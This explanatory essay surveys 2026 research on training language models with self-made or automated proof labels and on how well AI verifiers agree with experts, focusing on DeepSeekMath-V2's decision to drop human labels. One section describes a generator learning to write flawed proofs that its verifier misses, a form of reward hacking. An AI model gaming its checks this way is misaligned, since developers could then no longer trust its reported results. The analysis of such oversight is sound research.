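*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses by labelling its own work, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says of himself and B, "We are both knaves." A knight couldn't say this, so A is a knave. His statement must then be false, which makes B a knight. Each puzzle has one solution that a program can check, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

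The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. The researchers labelled a solution right if the share of favourable verdicts reached a threshold, such as 60%, and wrong if the share of unfavourable verdicts reached it. They discarded the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right to those labelled wrong, and repeated the training with true labels for comparison. They trained most of the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

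| Model and training | Before training | Self-made labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a second round on harder puzzles | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one round | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Self-made labels improved every model, but they recovered about 60% of the possible gain for Gemma 3 4B and only 16% for Qwen. These results slightly overstate the benefit, because the Gemma figures for self-made labels come from whichever threshold worked best. With three of the four thresholds, the smallest model was less accurate after training than before.

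The models' weakness as verifiers probably explains much of the shortfall. When Gemma 3 4B judged 100 solutions, it accepted 26 of the 50 right ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, which is not much better than guessing. Even after three rounds on the easy puzzles, the model reached only 44.1%, below the 46.6% it reached after one round with true labels.

The best result came from letting the model revise its work. Each training pair consisted of a solution the model rejected and a revision it accepted. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% with true labels. But the true-label run didn't include revisions and might have scored higher with them. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revising, partly because it often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

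The order of the labels mattered. When Gemma 3 4B trained first on self-made labels and then on true labels for harder puzzles, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true labels in both rounds. In the reverse order, self-made labels raised its accuracy from 46.6% to 48.0% at best, and some thresholds lowered it. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used true labels first, with human labels in the early iterations and none in the last two. Gemma 3 4B is a poor guide to what happened there, because it is a small model that can barely tell right solutions from wrong ones and DeepSeek's labelling rule is much more elaborate. Still, the result suggests that a limited supply of true labels may be more useful late in training than early.

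Outside the puzzles, the gains were small. After training on 20,000 varied problems, including some that asked for proofs, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 but did not improve on grade-school problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that models can't reliably spot plausible but flawed arguments in such problems. They couldn't confirm this, because many of the problems have no answer that a program can check.

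### Running the calculation

Some checks don't depend on a model's opinion at all. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add one to majority voting. A verifier model translates each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra weight in the vote:

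votes for an answer = unconfirmed solutions + ω × confirmed solutions

With ω = 5, suppose seven attempts at the restaurant bill give $96 and four give $108. The programs confirm one of the $96 attempts and three of the $108 attempts. The wrong answer, $96, then gets 6 + 5 = 11 votes and the right answer, $108, gets 1 + 15 = 16, so $108 becomes the label.

Python will multiply correctly, but it doesn't check whether the program matches the problem. If the verifier copies the omission from a wrong solution, it will write 4 × 20 × 1.2, and running the code will confirm the wrong answer, $96. In one test, the verifier's judgements were right only 73.2% of the time, even though it could run code. The method therefore gives confirmed solutions more votes rather than discarding the unconfirmed ones. When Liao and colleagues discarded the unconfirmed solutions, the results got worse.

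The method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, usually by between one and four points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The verifier was a separate programming model that was itself very poor at AIME problems. It raised accuracy to 18.3% without running any code, so about half of the gain came from the second model's judgment and half from running code. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own checks, accuracy reached only 16.7%, although two other models did almost as well checking themselves as they did with a separate verifier.

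Liao and colleagues saw a much larger effect on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two people. The verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Plain voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with Z3's checks raised it to 78.5%. A sentence like "B is a knave" translates almost directly into logic, and with the right constraints Z3 can find the solution by itself, so the labels in this test were probably close to ground truth.

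### Proof checkers and learned verifiers

For proofs, the strictest check of this kind is a proof assistant such as Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model released in 2025, writes its proofs in Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a flawed proof gets no reward, however persuasive it looks. The model can use Lean's error messages to revise proofs that fail.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original. If a translator turns "*x*³ − *x* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *x*" into a statement about even numbers only, Lean will accept a valid proof of the easier claim. A developer can check the statement once and then use it to judge any number of proofs, which is far less work than reading them all. But formal proofs are much harder to write than ordinary ones, and some areas of mathematics still lack the formal definitions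 that such proofs would need.

DeepSeek chose to check proofs written in ordinary language, so its verifier has to be a model. He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into two kinds. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. External rewards come from unlabelled text or from tasks where checking is easier than solving. They trained a model with self-verification, an external reward, and report that it kept improving without the collapse they had seen with intrinsic rewards, though they call this evidence preliminary.

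Their classification puts DeepSeekMath-V2 on the external side, since its rewards rely on it being easier to find faults in a proof than to write one. This makes sense with regard to collapse, because a generator rewarded for agreement can give the same answer to every problem, while one rewarded by DeepSeek's verifier has to write something that passes as a proof of the given theorem.

"External" also covers Lean, which fails in different ways from a learned verifier. Lean's rules don't depend on what the generator has learned, and they stay the same as it improves. DeepSeek's verifier can inherit the generator's mistakes from their shared checkpoint. Freezing a learned verifier would stop it from picking up new mistakes, but it would keep its existing blind spots, which the generator could learn to exploit. J-Zero's frozen Judge also stopped being useful after a few iterations, once the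 Solver had caught up with it.

If the model accepts a false lemma as both generator and verifier, retraining on automated labels won't correct the error, whereas in every iteration Lean would reject any proof that relied on the lemma.

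## How closely automated verdicts match expert grades

Lean applies fixed rules, but a learned verifier's reliability can be judged only by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. DeepSeek published no figures from its own comparison. In other researchers' published results, other verifiers ranged from agreeing fully with experts to accepting most flawed proofs.

### Proofs at university level

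For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with PhD-level training annotated 888 proofs written by language models. The problems came from university examinations, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. The experts read each proof to the end and marked errors as fatal if they broke the argument, or recoverable if they were local and a small correction would fix them.

One proof tries to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It establishes that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle, but never shows that one exists. The expert marked this gap as fatal. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because every other positive whole number has a larger square and so can't be the largest. The proof also mixes up a sign convention in an earlier step, which the expert marked as recoverable.

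Language models then judged the proofs without a reference solution. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
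| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than six in ten flawed proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) accepted far fewer but also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission or harmless notation. Two thirds of the flawed proofs it accepted contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap, and most of the others had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

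GPT-5.5-xhigh's error counts suggest that roughly half of the proofs are valid. If exactly half were valid, 75% of the proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts would be valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. A generator trained on Claude's verdicts would therefore get about four in ten of its rewards for flawed proofs.

### When the reasons have to match

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each verifier's report with the expert's notes. A report scores 1 if it finds all the errors that matter, and 0.75 if it finds the fatal one but misses some minor ones or adds a few weak objections. It scores 0.5 if it rejects the proof for mostly wrong reasons, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

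Even a baseless rejection earns half credit, so the last column of the table doesn't show the share of flawed proofs that a model rejected for the right reasons. Dividing that column by the rejection rate gives the average credit per rejection, about 0.75 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but when it did reject one, it had usually found the same error as the expert.

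The researchers call gpt-oss-120b a meta-verifier in this role and report that it agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. But its task is much easier than checking a proof. It sees the expert's comment and the step numbers of the faults, and is told to treat these as true and not to regrade the proof. It mostly has to decide whether two texts describe the same fault. When the same model judged proofs without the expert's notes, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to assess criticisms without an expert's answer, so the 96.7% figure is little evidence of that meta-verifier's reliability.

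### A verifier that needs eight approvals

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier of their own, starting from an open model called Intern-S2-Preview-35B and using about 2,000 expert annotations. They tested several versions on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained to give the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
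| Trained to match the experts' reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With more valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if all eight checks do | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the hard proofs contained errors, so training on them made the verifier reject proofs too often. To correct this, the researchers added about 1,200 valid proofs. They had models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, then kept the repairs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. The labels on these proofs are therefore pseudo-labels, although experts suggested the corrections.

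Requiring eight approvals caught another 8% of the flawed proofs and rejected only 2% of the valid ones. The eight checks still missed 15% of the flawed proofs, whereas independent checks would have missed almost none, so most of the remaining errors were ones that the verifier repeated across checks.

On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones, so the smaller trained model did better on both. The trained model's advantage may be smaller on new problems, because its training proofs were for problems in the same benchmark, and the 94 test proofs were new attempts but not necessarily at new problems. Its prompt can also include a reference solution. Each rate is based on perhaps 50 proofs, so a difference of five points could be due to chance.

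### The same grades with two different totals

Human graders gave DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale graded the same proofs 64 times each and gave them a mean score of 73.8%, almost 12 points higher.

The researchers then changed how they combined the 64 grades, giving a proof 0 if any grade was 0 and the mean otherwise. Under this rule, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.7%, about four points below the human score.

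Suppose a proof gets the full 7 points in 63 of 64 gradings and 0 in the other. Its mean is 6.89, but the new rule gives it 0. If the lowest grade had been 1, its score would have been 6.91. Like rejecting a proof after any objection, the rule works only if the grader rarely gives a 0 by mistake.

With the same grades, the choice of rule changed the total by 16 points, four times the gap between DeepSeekMath-V2 and Gemini Deep Think under human grading. A comparison between such systems could therefore depend on the rule.

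The close match with the human score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adopted the rule after seeing that the mean was too generous. They then used the rule to grade their own model, which scored 53.4% on the same problems, but they give no human score for comparison. Totals can also match when individual grades differ, as when humans give two proofs 7 and 0 and the automated grader gives them 0 and 7. The published totals therefore don't show how many valid proofs the rule rejected or how many flawed ones it accepted.

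NVIDIA's researchers also replaced a human grader with a language model for one problem. A former IMO gold medallist graded their model's other solutions to the 2025 contest, but its answer to Problem 2 relied on such long algebra that the researchers thought a person would find it hard to check every step. The grading model, which had a reference solution and marking scheme, gave that answer 7 of the 35 points their model earned in total.

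Of the graders in these studies, Speciale is the closest to DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, because DeepSeek trained Speciale with the same techniques. But NVIDIA used a different grading prompt and didn't have the model reassess each criticism. None of these studies tests DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier or its labelling rule.

The voting rule also affects results with models other than DeepSeek's. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap models a correct proof and the marking rubric, and had them judge 1,000 olympiad-level solutions that humans had graded. When all three models had to pass a solution, humans had also passed 85.5% of the accepted solutions, the highest share for any rule. A simple majority accepted 91.2% of the solutions that humans had passed, also the highest share for any rule.

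### Proofs of open research problems

In a test on unsolved problems, experts agreed with the system every time it accepted a proof. For *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 18 research projects from mathematicians who knew of no existing solutions. In their system, some agents write proofs and separate agents check them. The system first checks whether the proof addresses the problem exactly as worded and whether the theorems it cites exist. A verifier goes through the argument step by step only after these checks.

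With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts accepted all 17. This is impressive for research mathematics, but 17 is a small sample. Even if the 17 were independent, the true share of accepted proofs that are flawed could be as high as 16% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

The result is also one-sided, because An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected candidates. By the experts' verdicts, the verifier accepted no flawed candidates, so its true-negative rate was 100%, though the number of flawed proofs is unknown. Its true-positive rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all the rejected candidates were valid, to 100%, if none were. A mathematician with little time to read proofs may not mind losing some valid ones, but in training, each rejection of a valid proof would discourage the generator from writing good proofs.

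In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the checker rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, with the same verdicts in all three trials. One of the three wrong rejections is debatable because the proof inverted matrix entries that could be zero under the stated conditions. The human expert had accepted the proof because those entries are positive in practice.

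### Checking labels one slice at a time

Researchers who need thousands of labels can have people check a sample and discard the groups of labels that do badly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofVerifier* for a training set of about 20,000 proofs. Three models gave each machine-written proof a total of five verdicts, and the researchers kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts. They divided these into "slices" by problem source, proof-writing method and the model that wrote the proof.

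People then checked a sample from each slice in up to three rounds. For a slice to pass, the models' labels had to match human judgement on 75% of the sample in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The researchers accepted 18 of 30 slices, with an average agreement of 94.3%. They estimate that checking every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, while the audit took fewer than 100.

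Adding up the results for all the slices gives a less flattering picture of the unanimous votes:

| Slices | Agreement on "positive" proofs | Agreement on "negative" proofs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 accepted | 203 of 213 (95%) | 170 of 183 (93%) | 94% |
| 12 rejected | 122 of 145 (84%) | 67 of 116 (58%) | 72% |
| All 30 | 325 of 358 (91%) | 237 of 299 (79%) | 86% |

The models were unanimous on every proof in this table, but humans disagreed with about one label in seven. It isn't clear from the paper whether "positive" and "negative" refer to the models' verdicts or the humans', so these percentages can't be read as true-positive and true-negative rates.

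The 94.3% is probably a little too high even for the accepted slices, because the researchers used the same checks to choose the slices and to measure them. With 27 checked labels, a slice whose true agreement is 85% would reach the 90% threshold about one time in five. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of uncertainty. They calculate with 90% confidence that a slice that barely passes has a true agreement above 79.1%, which they consider good enough for training.

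The trained verifiers were tested on a harder set of 238 proofs, including some on which the five verdicts had disagreed. Two people labelled each proof, and 141 were valid and 97 flawed. The smallest verifier, with 8 billion parameters, was right 76.8% of the time, and the largest 82.4%. The smallest verifier's overall accuracy and its results for different kinds of error imply that it rejected about 57% of the flawed proofs and accepted about 90% of the valid ones.

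### Majority votes on questions about images

The answer votes used in self-training can do worse than these verdict votes. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRAM-VERIFIED SELF-EVOLUTION FOR VISION-LANGUAGE MODELS*, audited labels for 500 questions, such as how many mugs are in a picture. A system had generated the questions from photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics, and human raters compared the labels with these images.

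The researchers tested three ways of labelling the questions. One took the most common of five answers from a model, if that answer had more than 30% of the votes. Another had a model choose the best of the five. In the third, a model converted the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects, and a program calculated the answer from it. The model then checked each fact the program had used.

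| Method | Questions kept | Kept labels that were right | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model as judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
| Program with checked facts | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |

About 24% of the majority-vote labels were wrong. The program method gave almost the same number of correct labels as the vote and a fifth as many wrong ones, so it mostly dropped questions that it would have got wrong or that the vote did get wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the program method because the questions came from templates designed for programs to answer.

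An audit like this also covers only one stage of training. Heakl and colleagues cite two earlier systems in which pseudo-label accuracy fell during training, from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay and from 79% to 63% in R-Zero.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from how many of the proofs are flawed, because overall agreement combines the rates on valid and flawed proofs. Using the rates from the 888 university-level proofs, the two best-known models would agree with experts this often on other mixtures:

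| Share of valid proofs | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5-xhigh | A verifier that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 76% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 74% | 10% |

Claude looks much better than GPT-5.5-xhigh when most proofs are valid and much worse when most are flawed, even though the models are the same in both cases. When 90% of the proofs are valid, Claude agrees with the expert grades 91% of the time, barely better than the 90% it would get by accepting every proof without reading it.

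Kong and colleagues looked separately at 91 proofs for 31 doctoral-exam-level problems. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this group, compared with 79% in the whole set, but its score on flawed proofs rose from 55 to 64. It seems to have graded all the proofs more strictly. Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted about 96% of the valid ones. In NVIDIA's regrading of DeepSeekMath-V2, the automated score on the easy half of the test was 99.5% and the human score was 99.0%, but almost any lenient grader would match experts on proofs that are nearly all correct.

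Graders also apply different standards. The university-level benchmark counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors, not even recoverable ones, so a verifier can be marked wrong for accepting a valid argument with a slip in notation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), by contrast, includes a test on research papers that labels only the errors the papers' authors disclosed. If a verifier finds a real error that no author has disclosed, it counts as a false alarm.

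Experts and automatic verifiers may be judging different things. In *VeriMath* (2026), an automatic verifier accepted 94.0% of machine-written examination questions, but only about 56% passed review by mathematics teachers and other educators. The educators rated most of the questions as mathematically correct but rejected many because the level was wrong or the wording was unclear, so most of the 38-point gap doesn't come from mathematical mistakes by the verifier.

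Nor do experts always agree with each other. *GTBench* (2026) measures agreement on graduate-level graph theory with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders each pass half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 75% gives a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.5. κ ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 between pairs of experts, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between a model judge and two of those experts. On these answers, the model agreed with an expert about as well as some experts agreed with each other. But on some topics the model identified different faults than the experts did. On one topic, the experts mostly flagged invented claims where the model flagged the wrong algorithm.

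Measured agreement with experts may depend most on which proofs are chosen. For the university-level benchmark, Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate proof several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied, which removed easy cases. Yang and colleagues removed doubtful cases from their training data by keeping proofs only if all five verdicts agreed, then dropping the subsets in which people often disagreed with the models. The same verifier would therefore look much worse on the first set than on the second.

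Researchers can also choose a verifier's cut-off for rejecting proofs after seeing the results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a range of cut-offs. For each limit on wrongly rejected valid proofs, it reports the highest share of flawed proofs that any cut-off within that limit catches. It uses the same proofs to choose the cut-off and to measure the result. This is a fair way to compare methods treated the same way, but a developer who applied one of those cut-offs to new proofs should expect somewhat worse results.

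The experts' labels may also depend on the models. Kong and colleagues gave their annotators several machine-written assessments of each proof, with instructions not to trust them by default. If an annotator accepted a plausible but wrong assessment and a verifier later made the same mistake, their shared error would count as agreement.

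## Whether agreement with experts justifies removing them

DeepSeek's developers used no human labels in the last two iterations of training, and cited agreement with experts as the reason to trust the automated labels. Written out in full, the argument for doing this is:

1. On the proofs that experts checked, the automated labels agreed with the experts' verdicts.
2. The experts' verdicts were right.
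3. The proofs they checked resemble the ones that still need labels.
4. The agreement will last as training changes the generator.
5. So developers can label proofs without experts.

Shao and colleagues claim only that the labels agreed with experts' judgements, not that experts have become unnecessary in general, and they had experts grade the contest proofs. But without the other premises, agreement on a sample is no reason to trust labels that nobody checked.

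### What 94% agreement can hide

Suppose experts check 200 proofs and find that 180 are valid and 20 flawed. An automated labeller accepts all the valid proofs and catches 8 of the flawed ones. It agrees with the experts on 188 proofs, or 94%, yet it misses 60% of the flawed proofs. A labeller that accepted every proof would agree with the experts 90% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write agreement as

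agreement = *b* × true-positive rate + (1 − *b*) × true-negative rate

where *b* is the share of candidates that are valid. In the example, this is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 40% = 94%. The true-negative rate hardly affects the total because so few of the proofs are flawed.

The labeller also makes the generator look better than it is, because it accepts 96% of the proofs when only 90% are valid. Dorner and colleagues prove that a labeller with 94% agreement can be off by up to six percentage points in either direction. If a developer knew only the agreement rate, two generators would have to differ by more than 12 points to guarantee that the labeller ranked them correctly.

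Agreement is more informative when many of the proofs are flawed. The largest share of flawed proofs that a labeller can have missed is

(1 − agreement) / (1 − *b*)

If automated labels agree with experts on 94% of proofs, they could still miss up to 60% of the flawed proofs when a tenth of all the proofs are flawed, but only up to 12% when half are. This is a fair defence of DeepSeek's audit, because the developers wanted labels for proofs that were hard to verify, and such a set probably includes many flawed ones. However, they published neither the agreement rate nor the share of flawed proofs, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for DeepSeek's labels.

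Small audits add another uncertainty. If a labeller catches 8 of 20 flawed proofs, the 95% confidence interval for its true-negative rate runs from about 19% to 64%. Even a perfect record leaves room for error, as with the 17 research proofs that QED accepted and experts confirmed. After *n* acceptances without a mistake, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

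The limit is 16% for 17 acceptances without a mistake. It falls to 5% after 59 such acceptances and to 1% after 299.

### Experts who have seen the verifier's analysis

Experts also make mistakes. The judges recruited by Dekoninck and colleagues had an estimated error rate of about 5%, mostly on high-school problems. Research proofs are harder. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. A human review and 12 rounds of AI review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all missed the mistake. A system that proposes possible errors and then checks each one eventually found it.

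If experts and the verifier err on different proofs, the experts' mistakes lower the measured agreement, and the verifier looks worse than it is. But shared mistakes count as agreement, and they are more likely if the experts read the verifier's analysis before judging the proofs.

DeepSeek's annotators read such analyses before the developers automated the labelling. Shao and colleagues don't say whether the experts in the later quality checks also saw the analyses.

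Suppose an audit includes 100 flawed proofs, and the verifier finds the fault in 70 of them. An expert who reads the proofs without help finds 90 of the faults, including 27 of the 30 that the verifier missed. The verifier agrees with the expert on 63 of those 90, so the audit's estimate of the true-negative rate is 70%, which is correct. But an expert who only checks the faults that the verifier reports will confirm 70 and record no others, so the audit's estimate will be 100%.

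Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that a model's suggestions changed people's labels enough to make the model look much better. In their experiment, crowdworkers marked themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in 200 quotes from community conversations. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

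Asking several people didn't prevent this. The five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help, but 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Agreement among experts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they have all seen the same machine analysis.

The effect on mathematicians could be much smaller, because choosing themes is a subjective task and the annotators weren't specialists, but it may not disappear. In an objective task described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favorably corrected its labels less often and were less accurate overall.

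Sometimes the reference labels come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

Experts who use machine analyses may well produce better labels than experts who don't. A mathematician can check whether a reported gap in a proof exists, and the analyses can draw attention to faults that a person would have missed, as Huang and colleagues found when they reread their graders' verdicts. But experts can't measure how many faults the verifier misses unless they also search for faults without its help.

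### From the audited proofs to the rest

DeepSeek's labelling rule leaves a proof unlabelled when the evidence is unclear. If the experts checked only labelled proofs, their audit left out some of the hardest cases.

A discarded proof carries no label, so it does no harm when the developers train the verifier. But the verifier then scores every proof that the generator writes, including proofs that the labelling rule would have discarded. An audit of the labels doesn't show how reliable those scores are.

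An acceptance is also less trustworthy when fewer of the generator's proofs are valid. The table shows the share of accepted proofs that are valid for two verifiers that each accept 95% of valid proofs:

| Share of candidates that are valid | Verifier rejects 40% of flawed proofs | Verifier rejects 90% of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |
| 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 2% | 3% | 16% |

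An audit on fairly easy problems could find that 93% of the proofs the weaker verifier accepts are valid. On problems where only a fifth of the candidate proofs are valid, most of the proofs the same verifier accepts would be invalid.

On open problems, valid solutions can be even rarer. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied Google's Gemini to 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier filtered the results, and human experts evaluated what was left. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the team counted 13 problems as addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature.

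*One-Sided Verification* gives a formula for how much expert work such a search requires. With TPR and TNR for the true-positive and true-negative rates, the number of accepted candidates that experts have to read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − *b*)(1 − TNR) / (*b* × TPR)

For each valid proof it accepts, the weaker verifier in the table accepts about 1.1 proofs in total when 90% of candidates are valid, and 32 when only 2% are. Removing the experts at the 2% rate would mean treating 31 flawed proofs as correct for every valid one.

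The table keeps the verifier's error rates fixed, but these can also change with difficulty. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares the same model on competition and research problems, allowing it to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The model caught 70% of flawed solutions to Putnam problems and 58% of flawed solutions to research problems.

DeepSeek's situation may have been better than this. Shao and colleagues describe training the generator on a single collection of contest problems, so the share of valid proofs should rise as the generator improves, but the remaining flaws probably become harder to find. Suppose the share of valid proofs rises from 50% to 80%, while the verifier's true-negative rate falls from 85% to 40% and its true-positive rate stays at 95%. Then 86% of accepted proofs are valid both before and after. A developer who monitored only that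 percentage would not notice that the verifier now misses 60% of flawed proofs, up from 15%.

### A generator that adapts to its verifier

Even a fair audit covers only the proofs the generator was writing at the time. Training then changes the generator to earn higher scores, and it can do this by writing more valid proofs or more proofs with flaws that the verifier misses.

Suppose the generator makes 100 attempts at a hard problem. One is valid, 10 contain a gap that the verifier always misses, and 89 contain faults that it always catches. The verifier judges 90 of the 100 attempts correctly. Training rewards the 11 proofs that it accepts. If this continues until the generator writes only valid proofs and proofs with the missed gap, in the same 1:10 ratio, the verifier will judge only 9% of attempts correctly, even though it hasn't changed.

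The effect is much smaller on an easier problem. If 60 attempts are valid, 10 contain the gap and 30 contain faults that the verifier catches, agreement starts at 90% and falls to 86%. So training against an imperfect verifier does the most damage where valid proofs are rare, which is also where experts are most expensive to consult.

Yang and colleagues give a general warning in their survey that when the parts of a training loop develop together, they may adapt to one another while performance measured by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

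DeepSeek's cycle partly remedies this by retraining the verifier on the generator's new proofs, with labels based on many readings. Lasting agreement with experts is therefore more plausible than with a fixed verifier, except on gaps that every reading misses. Shao and colleagues don't say whether they repeated their quality checks after the generator had trained against a verifier that learned from the automated labels.

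### The case for automated labels

The best evidence for DeepSeek's decision comes from the finished model. Experts graded the contest proofs it wrote after two iterations without human labels, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam. That score would be very surprising if most of the automated labels had been wrong. Grading the final proofs also avoids several problems with auditing the labels, because the graders judge what the training was supposed to produce.

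Agreement with experts would be stronger evidence if the graders had been independent. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's result was officially certified. Shao and colleagues say only that "mathematical experts" assessed their model's proofs.

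The model also wasn't compared with a version that stopped before the last two iterations, or with one that used human labels throughout, so most of the improvement may have come from the earlier iterations. In the logic-puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues, self-made labels added little after a round of training on true labels. The contest results therefore show that two iterations without human labels didn't ruin the model, but not how much those iterations helped.

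A second argument in DeepSeek's favour is that confirming an error is easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification* tested this on research-level problems by giving the same model either a whole solution or a solution with one proposed error. The model scored 0.68 at telling bad cases from good ones with whole solutions and 0.90 with proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's rule, under which the model assesses each criticism, relies on this difference.

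However, the model can only confirm errors that are proposed to it. On another set of problems, the system in *One-Sided Verification* rejected about 85% of flawed solutions, and training it to judge proposed errors better didn't raise that figure. The researchers explain that the system was already rejecting as many flawed solutions as it could, given the errors its search proposed.

Labels for training don't have to be perfect. Wilson and colleagues found that scattered errors do much less harm than errors with a pattern, so a developer might accept labels that are 90% accurate if the remaining errors have little in common. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors have a pattern, so someone has to read the wrong labels and check for one, such as repeated gaps of the same kind.

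So the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that DeepSeek's automated labels were good enough for those two iterations. It doesn't justify relying on them for harder problems or many more iterations, or treating a proof as correct because the verifier accepts it.

### Has the cycle merely stopped improving?

In his notes on *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Albert Tam suggests that a cycle may stop needing human labels because it has "saturated", meaning that the generator no longer writes proofs that challenge the verifier. The automatic labels could then agree perfectly with experts and still barely improve the verifier.

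This is plausible, since the gap between producing and checking tends to close during self-training. But the absence of human labels isn't evidence of it, because the labelling rule lets developers discard unclear proofs. DeepSeek could have stopped using experts while the generator was still writing many proofs its verifier couldn't judge.

The model still had hard problems left to solve, as it scored only 61.9% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. But it might have run out of proofs useful for training the verifier. When it failed to solve a contest problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. Such proofs are easy to label, so they would add little to the verifier's training even though the generator still had much to learn.

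Three measurements from each iteration would help to settle the question:

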